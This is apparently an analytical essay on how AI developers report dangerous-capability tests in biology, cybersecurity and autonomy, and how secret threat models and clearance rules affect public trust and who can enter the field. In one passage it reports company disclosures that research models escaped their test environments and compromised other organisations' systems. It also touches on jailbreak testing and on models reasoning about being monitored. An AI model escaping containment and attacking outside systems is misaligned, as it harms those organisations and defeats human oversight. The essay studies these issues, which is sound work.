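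A confidence interval can't make up for the lack of a sample question. It estimates how the model would do on similar questions, but readers who haven't seen one can't tell what counts as similar. Reed and colleagues point out that the questions might call for facts or for plans, and that an acceptable answer might be a general summary or might need precise technical detail. A score of 60% would be far more worrying on planning than on recalling facts, where it could mean little more than that the model had learned some textbook material.

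### Missing data, missing reasoning and weak elicitation

A more serious criticism of the spring 2025 reports is that their results often didn't support the companies' claims that the models were safe enough to release. This was partly because companies withheld data. But they also left out reasoning they could have published safely, and some of their tests may have underestimated the models' capabilities.

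Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on each of three simulated computer networks, but gave no scores. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three, so Opus 4's results must have been high, but readers couldn't tell how high. Meta published even less about its Llama 4 models, reporting that it had tested them for biological and cyber risks but not what it found.

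OpenAI's biology results for o3 had a different gap. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. On one of its four tests, o3 scored near the top of the scale, and on the other three it matched or beat the human experts. OpenAI nonetheless placed the model below its threshold for high risk without explaining why. There may have been a good argument for this, since passing a question test is a long way from making a weapon.

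The other two companies left out similar steps. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the main bottlenecks in making such weapons, but didn't say what results would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Opus 4, which was released with it. That comparison doesn't show that Sonnet was safe, because Anthropic had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in Opus.

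A company can explain how it got from its scores to its conclusion without publishing its test questions, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave that reasoning out. The exception is when the explanation depends on a threat model too sensitive to describe.

Publishing more would reveal weak elicitation but wouldn't fix it, because the fault is in the test itself. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR had already measured Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't say what the difference was.

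The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, with a single attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is often more realistic, because someone using a model can usually try again and keep the best answer.

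The o3 report already included OpenAI's reply on elicitation, with the same "lower bound" warning as the company's later reports. The warning is fair, but it also makes a low score less reassuring.

The complaint about missing reasoning is the strongest part of this criticism because anyone can check it against the companies' reports. The evidence on elicitation is weaker. It comes from a few cases in which someone retested the same model or a company revised its score, so it can't show how common the problem was.

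### Later attempts to score disclosure

Since then, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) has scored companies' commitments to share test results, with scores ranging from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it had committed to publishing summaries and to informing the government and its own board. OpenAI, at 64%, had promised to publish the factors behind major release decisions, but not to alert anyone outside the company if a model reached its Critical level. Google DeepMind, at 43%, aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious risk to public safety, but had made no commitment to publish test results.

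A company can publish more than it has promised to. Google DeepMind, for example, published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without having committed to do so. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop whenever the results become awkward.

Other schemes grade a model's documentation as a whole. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) has 23 subsections and gives 60% of the marks to safety evaluation, critical risks and training data. Among the remaining items, a description of the model's architecture is worth 4%, the same as the entire section on reducing risks. A reader can learn little from such an overall score about how well a company reported a particular biology test.

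The largest audit covers AI testing in general. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to reproduce it, such as the prompt template and the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

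The audit relies on shared databases, so it may count a setting as missing when a company has published it only in its own report. It is harder to dismiss the audit's other main finding, that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Readers of a model report therefore usually have no second score to compare with the reported one, and when they do, the two often differ.

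### A report from September 2026

OpenAI's system card for Astra shows how reporting has changed since the o3 report, and how much it varies by subject. The table compares the card's reporting on biology, cybersecurity and autonomy tests with five of STREAM's criteria. STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, so the comparison is an informal reading, not an official score.

| STREAM criterion | Biology | Cybersecurity | Autonomy |
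|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Help for novices; the full attack scenarios are secret | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Speeding up AI research |
| Number of items | 60, 156 and 322 questions in three of the tests | 41 flaws in ExploitBench; one browser in the experts' own trial | One program that trains a small model |
| Scoring | Share of questions correct | Steps completed in ExploitBench; a working attack on the browser | Reduction in training time |
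| Elicitation | Scores with refusals counted as wrong and as correct | Source code, standard tools, up to 64 helper agents and 41 hours; the browser's settings are secret | One graphics processor |
| Comparison point | 12 scientists with doctorates on one test; expert opinion on three new ones | The browser's own defences | The best human solution, a 72% reduction |

The biology tests come with the most useful numbers. A reader can use them to work out margins of error, but can't judge how closely the tests match the secret attack scenarios.

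OpenAI described its cybersecurity elicitation in the kind of detail that Reed and colleagues had found lacking in 2025. It reported the hours and the number of helper agents, which give readers a good idea of the effort behind the result. It also publishes its definition of Critical, so readers can see roughly what would have led to a different verdict. But they can't repeat the browser attack without the details that OpenAI withheld.

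The autonomy test, which involves making a small training program run faster, is the easiest to understand. None of its details seem dangerous to publish, so outsiders could in principle try the same task. But the test covers only one task, and AI research involves much more than making programs faster.

OpenAI also reported 95% confidence intervals for its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacking program that the company hadn't used to train Astra. Those prompts matter because a model could learn to resist familiar attacks and still fail against new ones.

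The card has a dated change log, so someone reading it in October could see what had changed since publication. In the first month, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reasoned about being graded or monitored, saying that this would reduce confusion. The revised section on alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its makers intend, now states that a model isn't shown to be reliable just because no failures were observed.

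Tracking progress from one card to the next is still difficult. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores on its safety benchmarks with those in previous cards. An apparent trend across several cards could reflect changes in the tests.

### Findings that outsiders could not have discovered

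All of these checks start from something a company has chosen to publish. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz discussed incidents that outsiders knew about only because the companies involved had disclosed them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently reported that research models had got out of their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but wrote that outsiders had no way to "discover, reproduce, or verify" what had happened.

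STREAM would not have exposed these incidents. Its criteria cover how a company ran the tests in its report, and a company could satisfy all of them without mentioning that a model had broken out during some other test.

Incidents like these can change a company's view of the risk. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. If the companies had not disclosed those incidents, readers would have had no reason to question the old rating.

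## How hiding threat models affects the case for the risk

A threat model connects an AI model's test score to a claim of danger, and developers usually publish only parts of it. The score describes what the model can do, but the claim also depends on people wanting to cause harm, working through a series of steps, and getting stuck at one where the model helps. Without the full threat model, readers might not know how worried to be, even if a developer reported a biology test in full.

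### From a test score to a claim about risk

Anyone making the full argument for the risk has to choose an actor, such as a lone novice or a trained biologist, and set out the steps that person would take. They also have to identify the step that stops most people now, and show that the model would get the person past it when a search engine or a textbook would not. A test score supports only that last claim, and only if the test resembles that step.

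| Link | What is usually public in biology | What is usually public in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A broad category, such as novices | A broad category, or the model acting alone |
| Steps | General stages only | The general method; details of a flaw only after its repair |
| Bottleneck | A general description, such as laboratory skill | Finding a flaw, or turning it into a working attack |
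| What the model adds | Scores, but not how closely the test matches the bottleneck | Scores and counts of flaws, but few individual flaws |

In biology, readers tend to learn what was tested and what danger is claimed, but not how the two are connected, which is why STREAM has criteria on threat relevance. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picked out several new tests that OpenAI had used, including EUREKA-Bench, which measures whether a model can invent new prediction methods in computational biology. OpenAI says it runs this test because scientific creativity could lead to threatening lines of research that are hard to anticipate. That may be true, but readers can't tell from it which attack a high score would make easier.

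Reflection, another AI company, disclosed more of the chain for its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study of whether Beam gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The experts who helped write the marking scheme included specialists in the 1918 influenza virus. Readers therefore know the actor, the task and the comparison. They also know the gaps, because the company acknowledges that nobody did laboratory work and that the result was not statistically significant.

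### How doubt about a hidden test weakens its result

A worked example shows how much hiding the threat model can matter. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a model offers real uplift, meaning it would help an attacker substantially. The developer then announces that the model has passed a test. If the test is valid, a model with real uplift passes 80% of the time, and a model without it passes 10% of the time.

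Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would offer real uplift, and 80 of those would pass, as would 90 of the other 900. So 80 of the 170 models that pass would offer real uplift, and the sceptic's belief should rise from 10% to about 47%.

Now suppose the developer hasn't disclosed what the test involves. The sceptic thinks it 50% likely that models pass it 80% of the time whether they offer uplift or not, as might happen with a quiz on textbook facts. The 100 models with real uplift still produce 80 passes. The other 900 now produce 405, because their average pass rate is 45%, halfway between 10% and 80%. Belief rises only to about 16%:

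0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 0.16

Adding more secret tests may not help. If the sceptic's doubts about each test are independent, five passes would raise their belief to about 66%. But if all the tests depend on the same hidden threat model, they may be either all valid or all useless. In that case the sceptic's belief cannot rise above about 18%, however many tests the AI passes.

Secrecy also makes it less reassuring when a model fails a dangerous-capability test. The sceptic's belief would fall to about 2.4% if the model failed a test known to be valid, but only to 3.9% if it failed the undisclosed one.

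This arithmetic treats uplift as all or nothing and ignores how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. The 50% is only the sceptic's guess. A reader who trusted the developer more, and put the chance of a useless test at 10%, would end up at 34%. A company's behaviour can also be evidence, for instance if it gives up revenue by holding a model back. Publishing a threat model could raise or lower the sceptic's initial 10%, because readers might find the attack more plausible than they expected or notice a step that wouldn't work.

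### Epoch AI's review of biology tests

Readers have doubted both the tests that developers describe and the ones they don't. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biology tests. Ho and Berg work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. They concluded that the tests didn't give strong evidence that language models could help amateurs develop biological weapons.

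Ho and Berg found no published information on such tests for four of the companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models scored close to the maximum on most of the publicly described benchmarks. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was the most informative, because it covers practical know-how that is hard to look up. In one of the others, models look for errors that the test's designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could use the correct protocol.

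Companies had given too little detail about most of their other tests for anyone to judge them. In one Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and the threshold for significant extra risk was five times the score of people who had only the internet. They scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accepted that companies might have left out some details because they were hazardous, though that is unlikely to explain the missing score range.

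Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt that language models add much to the risk. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skill that people learn only by doing. The other is that making a virus takes equipment that is expensive and hard to get without being noticed. The companies' tests barely addressed either objection. Ho and Berg weren't sure how strong the objections were, since virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

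They nonetheless judged that Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stricter protections, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did so because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic technical training. Weak evidence of danger is compatible with that decision, because the tests were equally poor at showing that the model was safe. This reasoning supports a precaution that a company applies to its own product, but it would be less persuasive as grounds for restricting everyone else.

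### Harder tests and what they found

Luca Righetti, one of the three researchers who graded the spring 2025 model reports, had foreseen this problem in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When a model passes a rule-out test, the result proves little, so experts can object that the real task is harder. Companies then write a harder test, and the same thing happens. Righetti worried that models might soon pass every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

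Righetti proposed starting from a test that would settle the matter. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. They would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Even if that trial proved impractical, Righetti wanted people to agree in advance on some tests realistic enough to justify action.

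Righetti later helped to run a trial that did part of this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

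Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) without it. For growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

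*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task to explain the poor result. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces of DNA and only 12 of them had succeeded, which suggested that poor hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

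The models had often given bad advice on a step that needed no physical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect newer models to help novices more. The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since people who chose the right DNA were perhaps more careful in general. Still, the reanalysis points to a different bottleneck, and it was possible only because the researchers had access to the detailed records.

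Studies of computer-based tasks and protocol writing have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested this in a real laboratory, found that models make a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. This is consistent with the trial, in which a few novices succeeded, because AISI's statement doesn't include a success rate.

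All these studies concern novices, who may not be the most worrying group. The same review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), acknowledged that the laboratory trial directly addressed only one threat model and that trials with expert teams would be much harder to run. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

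### Claude Mythos Preview

In cybersecurity, the evidence behind a secret claim can come out within months, as software maintainers repair the flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, which would use it to secure important software under Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In their tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

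Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws but could describe very few, because more than 99% were still unrepaired. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes of some of the secret documents. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then, outsiders can't use the hash to check whether the flaw is real.

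A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a measured reaction among security professionals, some of whom considered the wider alarm overblown. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" and called the project a fantastic PR move. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

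Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into an attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People disagreed in public partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic released to its partners.

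The reviewers had better evidence for this than Anthropic's word. AISI had run its own tests of the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

Epoch AI could not establish how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase might reflect how hard people were looking. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than previous tools.

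As of April, contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws nearly five months after the launch, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities. The ledger covered only 2,736 of 26,153 findings. Among flaws listed with ratings from both the model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws, but the ledger listed 202.

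Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than repaired ones. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic, since repairs take time. The 247 entries are 9% of the whole ledger, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure, although maintainers have yet to confirm most of the rest. The severity ratings are a bigger problem. The samples differ, but the model's ratings look inflated in both of the later ones, and outsiders could not have known that in April.

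### The sceptics' objection

Sceptics object that citing information hazards can protect a weak claim. When an argument is secret, outsiders cannot test its weakest step or tell whether the argument is strong.

Public arguments about biological risk often leave open whether access to a technology gives someone the ability to cause a catastrophe. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023), part of a long series by the philosopher David Thorstad criticising estimates of catastrophic risk, examines the views of another philosopher, Toby Ord. Ord has argued that as biotechnology becomes easier to use, the number of people who could use it grows thousands or millions of times, and so does the chance that one of them wants a worldwide catastrophe. This shows a large risk only if people with access to the technology could use it to cause one. Threat models are supposed to supply the evidence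 for that, but they are mostly secret.

Some people inside the field share the concern. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed biosecurity experts for *Anonymous answers*, and one suspected "severe mistakes in people's threat models" that nobody could identify or challenge without more information. This expert had seen how the people who hold such secrets reason about other subjects, and didn't think they were right often enough to deserve that much trust. Another expert said that secrecy leads people to overestimate or underestimate risks, and makes outsiders doubt that the worries are justified.

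The objection is stronger when the claim supports restrictions on other people. Righetti cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Governments have already written biological risk into rules for AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites a 2023 US executive order that set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump later revoked the order.

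Sceptics sometimes add that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products. That is plausible for a tool that finds software flaws, because customers will pay for it. It is less plausible for biology, where, as Ho and Berg point out, a company has reason to test or report too little because a finding of danger brings costly safeguards.

### Arguing for the risk without the secrets

People who take the risk seriously can reply that showing a threat is plausible doesn't require secret details. They can argue from general bottlenecks, past weapons programmes, and the judgement of experts who have seen more than the public.

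Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, take the first approach. With colleagues at SecureBio, they divide laboratory know-how by how long it takes to learn. A beginner can learn manual techniques within days if supervised, or weeks if not, but learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. Each year, about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter a competition to engineer living things.

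The laboratory trial lets outsiders test part of this. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on skills learned from a mentor. This result supports Jia and colleagues. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though the researchers had supplied the materials and simplified some of the work. The premise that the simplest route needs only basic skills is the hardest to support in public, because fully supporting it would mean identifying the route.

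Past programmes show that some groups have wanted biological weapons. Besides Al-Qaeda, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make them in the 1990s. Its attempts failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead. The case also supports sceptics of the risk, because even a well-funded group could not overcome the obstacles. It does not show whether a modern AI model would have helped.

Relying on experts is reasonable when they have seen the evidence and have no product to sell. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview carry more weight than such a warning because AISI described what it measured.

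Experts did badly in a rare test of their judgement in biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40% with AI. The true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer with 8% and 16%. The result shows that expertise in virology is a poor substitute for evidence about what novices can do. These virologists were not relying on secret threat models, so it doesn't show that such models are wrong.

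Together these arguments make the threat plausible enough to justify research and some precautions. They can't show how large the threat is, or that a particular model has made it worse. To show either, someone has to compare the test with the full threat model, even if only trusted parties can do so.

### "Not shown" and "not true"

The sceptics are right that a secret argument shouldn't persuade the public very much, but the danger it describes may still be real. A careful developer will withhold the most convincing details of a real danger, and if the danger isn't real, there are no such details to publish. The public sees much the same thing either way, so a lack of public proof is only weak evidence of safety.

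In a post on Mythos, Schneier fairly criticized Anthropic for not releasing enough detail. But the post's claim that Mythos was no better at finding flaws went further than the evidence, which according to Epoch AI left the size of any improvement unclear.

It is just as easy to read too much into the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial shows that models from mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show that the models made no difference, and it can't settle what the models of late 2026 would do.

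But because the design was public, people who disagreed about the risk could all learn from the result. Before seeing it, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey put the chance of a major disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028, by accident or on purpose, at a median of 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change. The median fell to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, though by then they had also seen one another's forecasts.

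Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a future result would mean, which is close to the advance agreement that Righetti had wanted. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. This fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double their estimate, presumably because the laboratory tasks are just one part of causing an outbreak.

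## How secrecy affects who can enter the field

The laboratory trial with novices was useful for teaching as well as for evidence, because anyone can read how the researchers chose the tasks and judged success. Most biological tests of AI models are described in far less detail. To learn to design such tests, a newcomer has to understand the problem, find realistic practice material and get criticism from someone experienced. To get paid for the work, they then have to prove that skill to an employer and pass the employer's checks. Secrecy can stop people at any of these steps, but so can ordinary obstacles such as lacking a doctorate.

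No published study appears to measure how many people secrecy keeps out of the field. The evidence is testimony, mostly from biosecurity (the older field of preventing dangerous outbreaks and biological attacks), and the requirements that employers and training programmes set for applicants.

### Who has described the problem

Crawford and colleagues wrote their forum post before 2020, years before companies tested chatbots for biological risk. They wrote it for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of them, who was near the edge of the field, commented that they had only a bachelor's degree related to biology and pursued biological risk as a hobby alongside a career in analysis.

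80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen experts whom it considered trustworthy and established in the field, and published 11 of their answers about information hazards. The experts worked in governments, foundations, universities and companies. All were at least mid-career, and only some were effective altruists. The group therefore included no newcomers and nobody who had tried to enter the field and given up.

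These sources are not fully independent. Tessa Alexanian, who presented the interview series with Anemone Franz, also co-wrote the best-known guidance for newcomers, which recommends Crawford and colleagues' post.

### Understanding the problem

Crawford and colleagues argue that a culture of secrecy makes it harder for early-career researchers to find information, funding and mentors. They give the hypothetical example of a talented biology graduate who reads effective altruists' discussions, sees little about the worst biological risks, concludes that nobody there takes those risks seriously, and goes elsewhere. Their one real example, of laboratories that gave up valuable pathogen research because regulations had made it too expensive, shows an effect of regulation rather than secrecy.

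When one expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours started in biosecurity, they struggled even to work out what the problem was because colleagues wouldn't spell it out. The expert had since met many early-career researchers who worried that someone might misuse their own work. Some hadn't known that anyone worked on the issue, and others had struggled to enter the field because they didn't know the right people.

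A second expert said that setting priorities is hard without a detailed picture of what the job is for, and much harder for people one or two levels down. This expert called the experience demoralising and thought it produced unhealthy status hierarchies. The other nine did not describe newcomers being shut out, but the interviews were about managing hazards, not recruitment.

People who want to test AI models have an easier start than these experts did, because they can spend an afternoon reading model reports and learn that the problem exists and roughly how companies test for it. They have more trouble later, when they try to design better tests without knowing the secret attack scenarios.

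### Practice material in the three domains

Cybersecurity is the easiest of the three domains to practise in. Beginners can enter capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. They can also study thousands of published flaws and the patches that fixed them. This practice is close to the professional work. AISI's *Cybersecurity Engineer* role is to build practice networks and capture-the-flag tasks for testing AI models. For similar work, the institute has given a year's experience as a penetration tester, someone paid to attack clients' systems, as one example of a suitable background.

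Autonomy tests mostly consist of programming and machine-learning research, which people can practise without hazardous information. METR has released the tasks in RE-Bench, and newcomers can practise speeding up the training of a small model with little more than a graphics processor. They can't practise on tests built from a company's own systems, such as Anthropic's CoBench. They may be able to move into autonomy testing from cybersecurity, though, since the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team* covers both subjects.

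Biology offers newcomers the least, but in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian list topics that they and several experienced colleagues consider safe for beginners. The version last updated in May 2024 is for people taking an introductory course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The safe topics include how much language models can explain about developing classic weapons agents such as anthrax, and the published methods of measuring this. They link to an OpenAI study, a RAND report and a public set of test questions as examples. They warn that information about whether models can think up new biological weapons could be hazardous.

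They also advise course members not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm, for instance by red-teaming. That is sensible for strangers on an introductory course. But devising attack scenarios is a large part of what professional evaluators do in biology, so newcomers can learn how to run a test without learning how to choose what to test.

| | Cybersecurity | Autonomy | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
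| Public practice material | Contests, published flaws and their patches | Programming and machine-learning tasks | Some question sets, published studies, harmless laboratory work |
| How beginners know they have succeeded | The attack works | The program scores higher or runs faster | Usually an expert has to judge |
| What they can't see | Unrepaired flaws | Companies' internal tasks and research data | Attack scenarios and many test questions |
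| What they can show an employer | Contest results, flaws they have reported | Code and scores | Papers and tests on harmless subjects |

### Getting feedback

In biology, the need for an expert judge hinders newcomers more than the shortage of material does. Someone practising on a known software flaw finds out immediately whether the attack works, and can try again. But a newcomer who writes a question about a failed virology experiment needs a virologist to judge whether the answer is right and whether the question is hard. They may also need a biosecurity specialist to judge whether the question is safe to show the virologist.

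Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend consulting other people, ideally senior ones, before publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon about catastrophic biological risks. The advice is sound, but people who already know someone senior can follow it much more easily.

Asking can also be risky for the person who asks. One of the experts in the 80,000 Hours interviews warned that people who raise frightening scenarios without some skill can lose credibility that is hard to regain. A cautious beginner may therefore not ask, and adopt senior people's conclusions without seeing the reasons for them.

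### Proving skill to an employer

A person who spends a year writing test questions under a confidentiality agreement can't put them in a portfolio. They can name the employer and perhaps the subject, but a future employer has to rely on references, which favours people with contacts.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advertised a government post in May 2026, *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, that requires a year's experience of chemical and biological security tests of AI systems. This could include writing questions or marking schemes and assessing a model's answers. Few places outside AI companies, government institutes and a handful of research organisations offer such work. Asking for some experience is reasonable for a senior post, but having so few places to gain it limits who can qualify.

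CAISI sets a different requirement for people who would evaluate specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. It accepts relevant scientific publications as evidence of research experience, and its example for the higher grade is having created a widely used benchmark or model. A researcher can build that kind of record in public, without access to anyone's attack scenarios.

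Employers can also test applicants directly. Candidates for the AI Security Institute's post of *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, for which applications closed in September 2026, had to complete a take-home exercise and then discuss it with one of the institute's specialists. Such exercises let people show what they can do without revealing a former employer's secrets.

### Citizenship and clearance

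Security clearances are the clearest way secrecy limits entry, because employers state the requirement openly. CAISI hires only cybersecurity evaluators who already hold a current TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top-secret intelligence. It sets the same condition for its chemical and biological lead, who must also be an American citizen. People can't apply for this clearance on their own; a government agency or contractor has to sponsor them. CAISI advertised both jobs under special hiring rules for occupations in which its parent agency has a "severe shortage of candidates", and the clearance requirement shrinks the pool further.

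The notice for the job evaluating specialised biological models doesn't require a clearance. So the domain with the best practice material isn't always the easiest to get hired in. A talented young hacker without a clearance can't become a CAISI cyber evaluator, while a computational biologist with a good publication record might get the biological-model job.

Britain's institute is more open to people without clearance, because it sponsors successful candidates to get it. But the biological research post above requires Developed Vetting, the higher of the two clearances, and candidates for that typically need around ten years of residence in the UK. The job advertised in the AI Security Institute's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* is open only to British nationals, and the work includes building up the team's use of secure computers.

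These rules are stricter than the AI Security Institute's usual ones. According to its *Careers* page, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, and not every role requires vetting. A foreign virologist who moved to London in 2022 could therefore apply for many of the institute's technical jobs, but would probably have to wait until about 2032 for the biological research post.

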